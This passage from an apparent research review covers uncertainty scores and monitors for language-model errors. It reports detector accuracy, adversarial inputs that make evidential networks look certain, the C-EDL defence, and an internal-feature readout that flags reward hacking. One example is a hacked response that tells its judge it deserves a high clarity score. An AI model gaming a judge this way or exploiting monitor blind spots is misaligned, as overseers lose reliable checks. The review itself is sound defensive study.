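Here $\pi$ is how common each association was in the training data, and $q$ is the probability that each association gives to its own answer. If the shortcut was nine times as common as the other association and both have the same $q$, the wrong answer gets a probability of 0.9, and a monitor that uses MSP will probably accept it.

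The formula assumes that the question's details do not affect the balance between the two associations, though that effect is much of what the theory has to explain. The simplest version of the theory, that models pick whichever scientist appeared most often in their training data, also fails a test. It predicts more frequent errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but all the tested models erred less often in those cases. The team suggests that specific associations, such as the link between a person and an award, matter more than fame, but they could not measure these in the companies' private training data.

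They also tested whether several detectors could find the errors, using answers from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 |
| Best hidden-state detector | The model's internal features | 0.657 |
| MiniCheck, comparing both candidates | Full profiles of both scientists | 0.987 |

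Repeated answers were a poor sign of errors because the model was often consistently wrong. The last detector succeeded because it had outside evidence. The questions were designed to trap models, so neither the error rates nor the detection results apply to ordinary use.

#### How common these errors are

The share of errors that models make despite knowing the answer depends heavily on what counts as knowing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put the share at 62% to 64% for two models on factual questions. They counted an answer as known if the model gave it at least once across many rewordings, instructions and sampling settings. The typical question in this group got a right answer in only 13% to 17% of its rewordings, so some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. Requiring six right answers out of six gives a far smaller share.

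Kim's team also measured how many errors seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. On average, the detectors missed 36% of the errors that rewording the question could correct and 34% of those that the models repeated confidently under every wording. They missed only 23% of the errors on questions where no wording produced the right answer but at least one led the model to express doubt. Miss rates varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points.

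Readers can't rely on a model's tone to tell whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

### Scores shaped by training or by an attacker

Some training directly discourages a model from showing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and standard tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then averages 0.2 points, more than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost half a point, the same guess would average −0.2, and admitting ignorance would score better. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how existing tests score answers.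 Their argument applies most directly to the doubt a model expresses in words, so a model could learn to sound certain while its token probabilities still give some indication that an answer is unreliable.

An attacker can also alter an input so that a wrong answer looks certain. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) argue in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* that evidential networks are especially vulnerable because they compute their evidence in a single pass and have nothing to check it against. In one example, the researchers gave a network trained on digits a picture of clothing and altered the picture more and more strongly. The total evidence rose until the network treated the picture as a familiar input.

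Their defence, C-EDL, works with a network that has already been trained. It makes several copies of the input, each changed in a way that should not affect the right answer, and runs the network on every copy. It then computes two measures of conflict. The first is the average relative spread of the Dirichlet parameters. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

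where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\alpha_k$ across the copies. Suppose two copies give parameters of (28, 1, 1) and (10, 19, 1). Both have a total of 30 and a vacuity of 0.1, so vacuity shows nothing unusual, but the relative spread is 0.46. It would be zero if the copies agreed exactly. The second measure rises when a single copy gives strong evidence for competing classes, much as dissonance does. When C-EDL detects conflict, it reduces the total evidence, which raises vacuity.

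C-EDL cut the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepted by up to about 55%, and the share of attacked inputs by up to about 90%. These are the largest reductions across many datasets and attacks, so the typical reduction is smaller. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high, and the monitor accepted only slightly fewer of them. C-EDL loses part of the speed advantage of evidential networks because it has to run the network on every copy. An attacker who knew about the check might still evade it, as with the stability score for ordinary classifiers.

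### The case for using the signals

In the *HACK* experiments, errors from missing knowledge far outnumbered errors on known questions. Llama-3.1-8B never gave the right answer to 30.6% of trivia questions and always gave it to 66.0%. When Simhi and colleagues used more natural prompts, the model got 5.2% of these known questions wrong, or 3.4% of all questions. Across three models and two sets of questions, questions the model never answered correctly were roughly 9 to 25 times as common as errors on known questions. High-certainty errors on known questions affected at most about 1.5% of questions. Uncertainty scores may still miss some of the other errors, because a model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it has never learned the right one.

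Models can often express doubt when they lack an answer. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, 36% of errors were on questions that the model answered wrongly and without any doubt under every wording. That share fell to 4% after they added a prompt inviting the model to say "I don't know". On most of these questions, the model then expressed doubt at least once. A monitor that checks only one response may miss that doubt. The detectors also missed half of the remaining confident errors.

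A second model can expose some errors that the first repeats confidently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, even among the 5% of answers that looked most certain by a single model's own score, models disagreed significantly more on the wrong answers. This may be because models mostly make different errors. In the *HACK* results, when two models both knew the answers, only 9% to 16% of the questions that either model got wrong were ones that both got wrong.

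Some alignment researchers want uncertainty estimates so that AI systems will defer to people. Trinh's team argues that designers can't prepare an agent for every situation, so it should recognise unfamiliar ones and ask a supervisor. When it should ask depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a request for help. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the agent should ask whenever the chance of one is above 1%. This rule could prevent many serious errors in unfamiliar situations, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities, and it fails where the agent is wrongly certain.

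### A separate readout for reward hacking

Signals from inside a model may reveal some errors that its outputs hide. Kim's team found that detectors based on internal features were the best uncertainty detectors for errors that no rewording could correct. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, published in October, built an uncertainty score from such features without using any labelled errors:

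1. Collect words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "unknown", and words that express certainty, such as "doubtless". Sort them into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. For each word, find the direction in the model's internal features that makes the model more likely to say it.
3. In each category, subtract the average direction for certainty from the average direction for doubt.
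4. When the model finishes its reasoning, measure how strongly its features point in the four resulting directions. Multiply this by the average entropy of the token probabilities during the reasoning.

The team tested the score on mathematics, science and factual questions. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, so the team compared only answers of similar length. In that comparison, the score had AUROCs of 0.684 for Gemma 4, 0.710 for Qwen3.5 and 0.683 for Magistral 1.1, compared with 0.662, 0.691 and 0.636 for the best rival scores. The internal directions also affect behaviour, since a model began to hesitate even on simple questions when the team pushed its features along them.

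Braun and colleagues had no ready-made list of words for reward hacking, so they built a different readout, starting from 100 pairs of responses to the same tasks. In each pair, one response gamed the stated measure of success and the other did the task properly. For example, when the task was to explain a complex concept clearly, the hacked response described photosynthesis in technical language and then told the judge that the explanation deserved a high clarity score.

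The team fed hacked and proper responses through each model and found the words that best matched the difference between their features. For Gemma these included "ironically" and "bizarre", and for Magistral "joke" and "fake". A direction built from such words separated hacked from proper responses in 30 new pairs with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93. It also worked on kinds of cheating that were not used to build it, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. Response length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.60.

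These results show that a model's features can contain information about cheating and that a monitor can detect it with a score built for that purpose. The team reports no test of whether the uncertainty score would miss the same cheating. The two scores may overlap, since the uncertainty score also counts "bizarre" as a word for ambiguity.

The results also do not show that the readout can detect an intention to cheat, because the team, rather than the models, supplied the hacked responses. The readout worked best on responses that looked absurd, such as those that addressed the judge or piled up adjectives, and worst on cheating that looked like ordinary text, including plausible invented citations.
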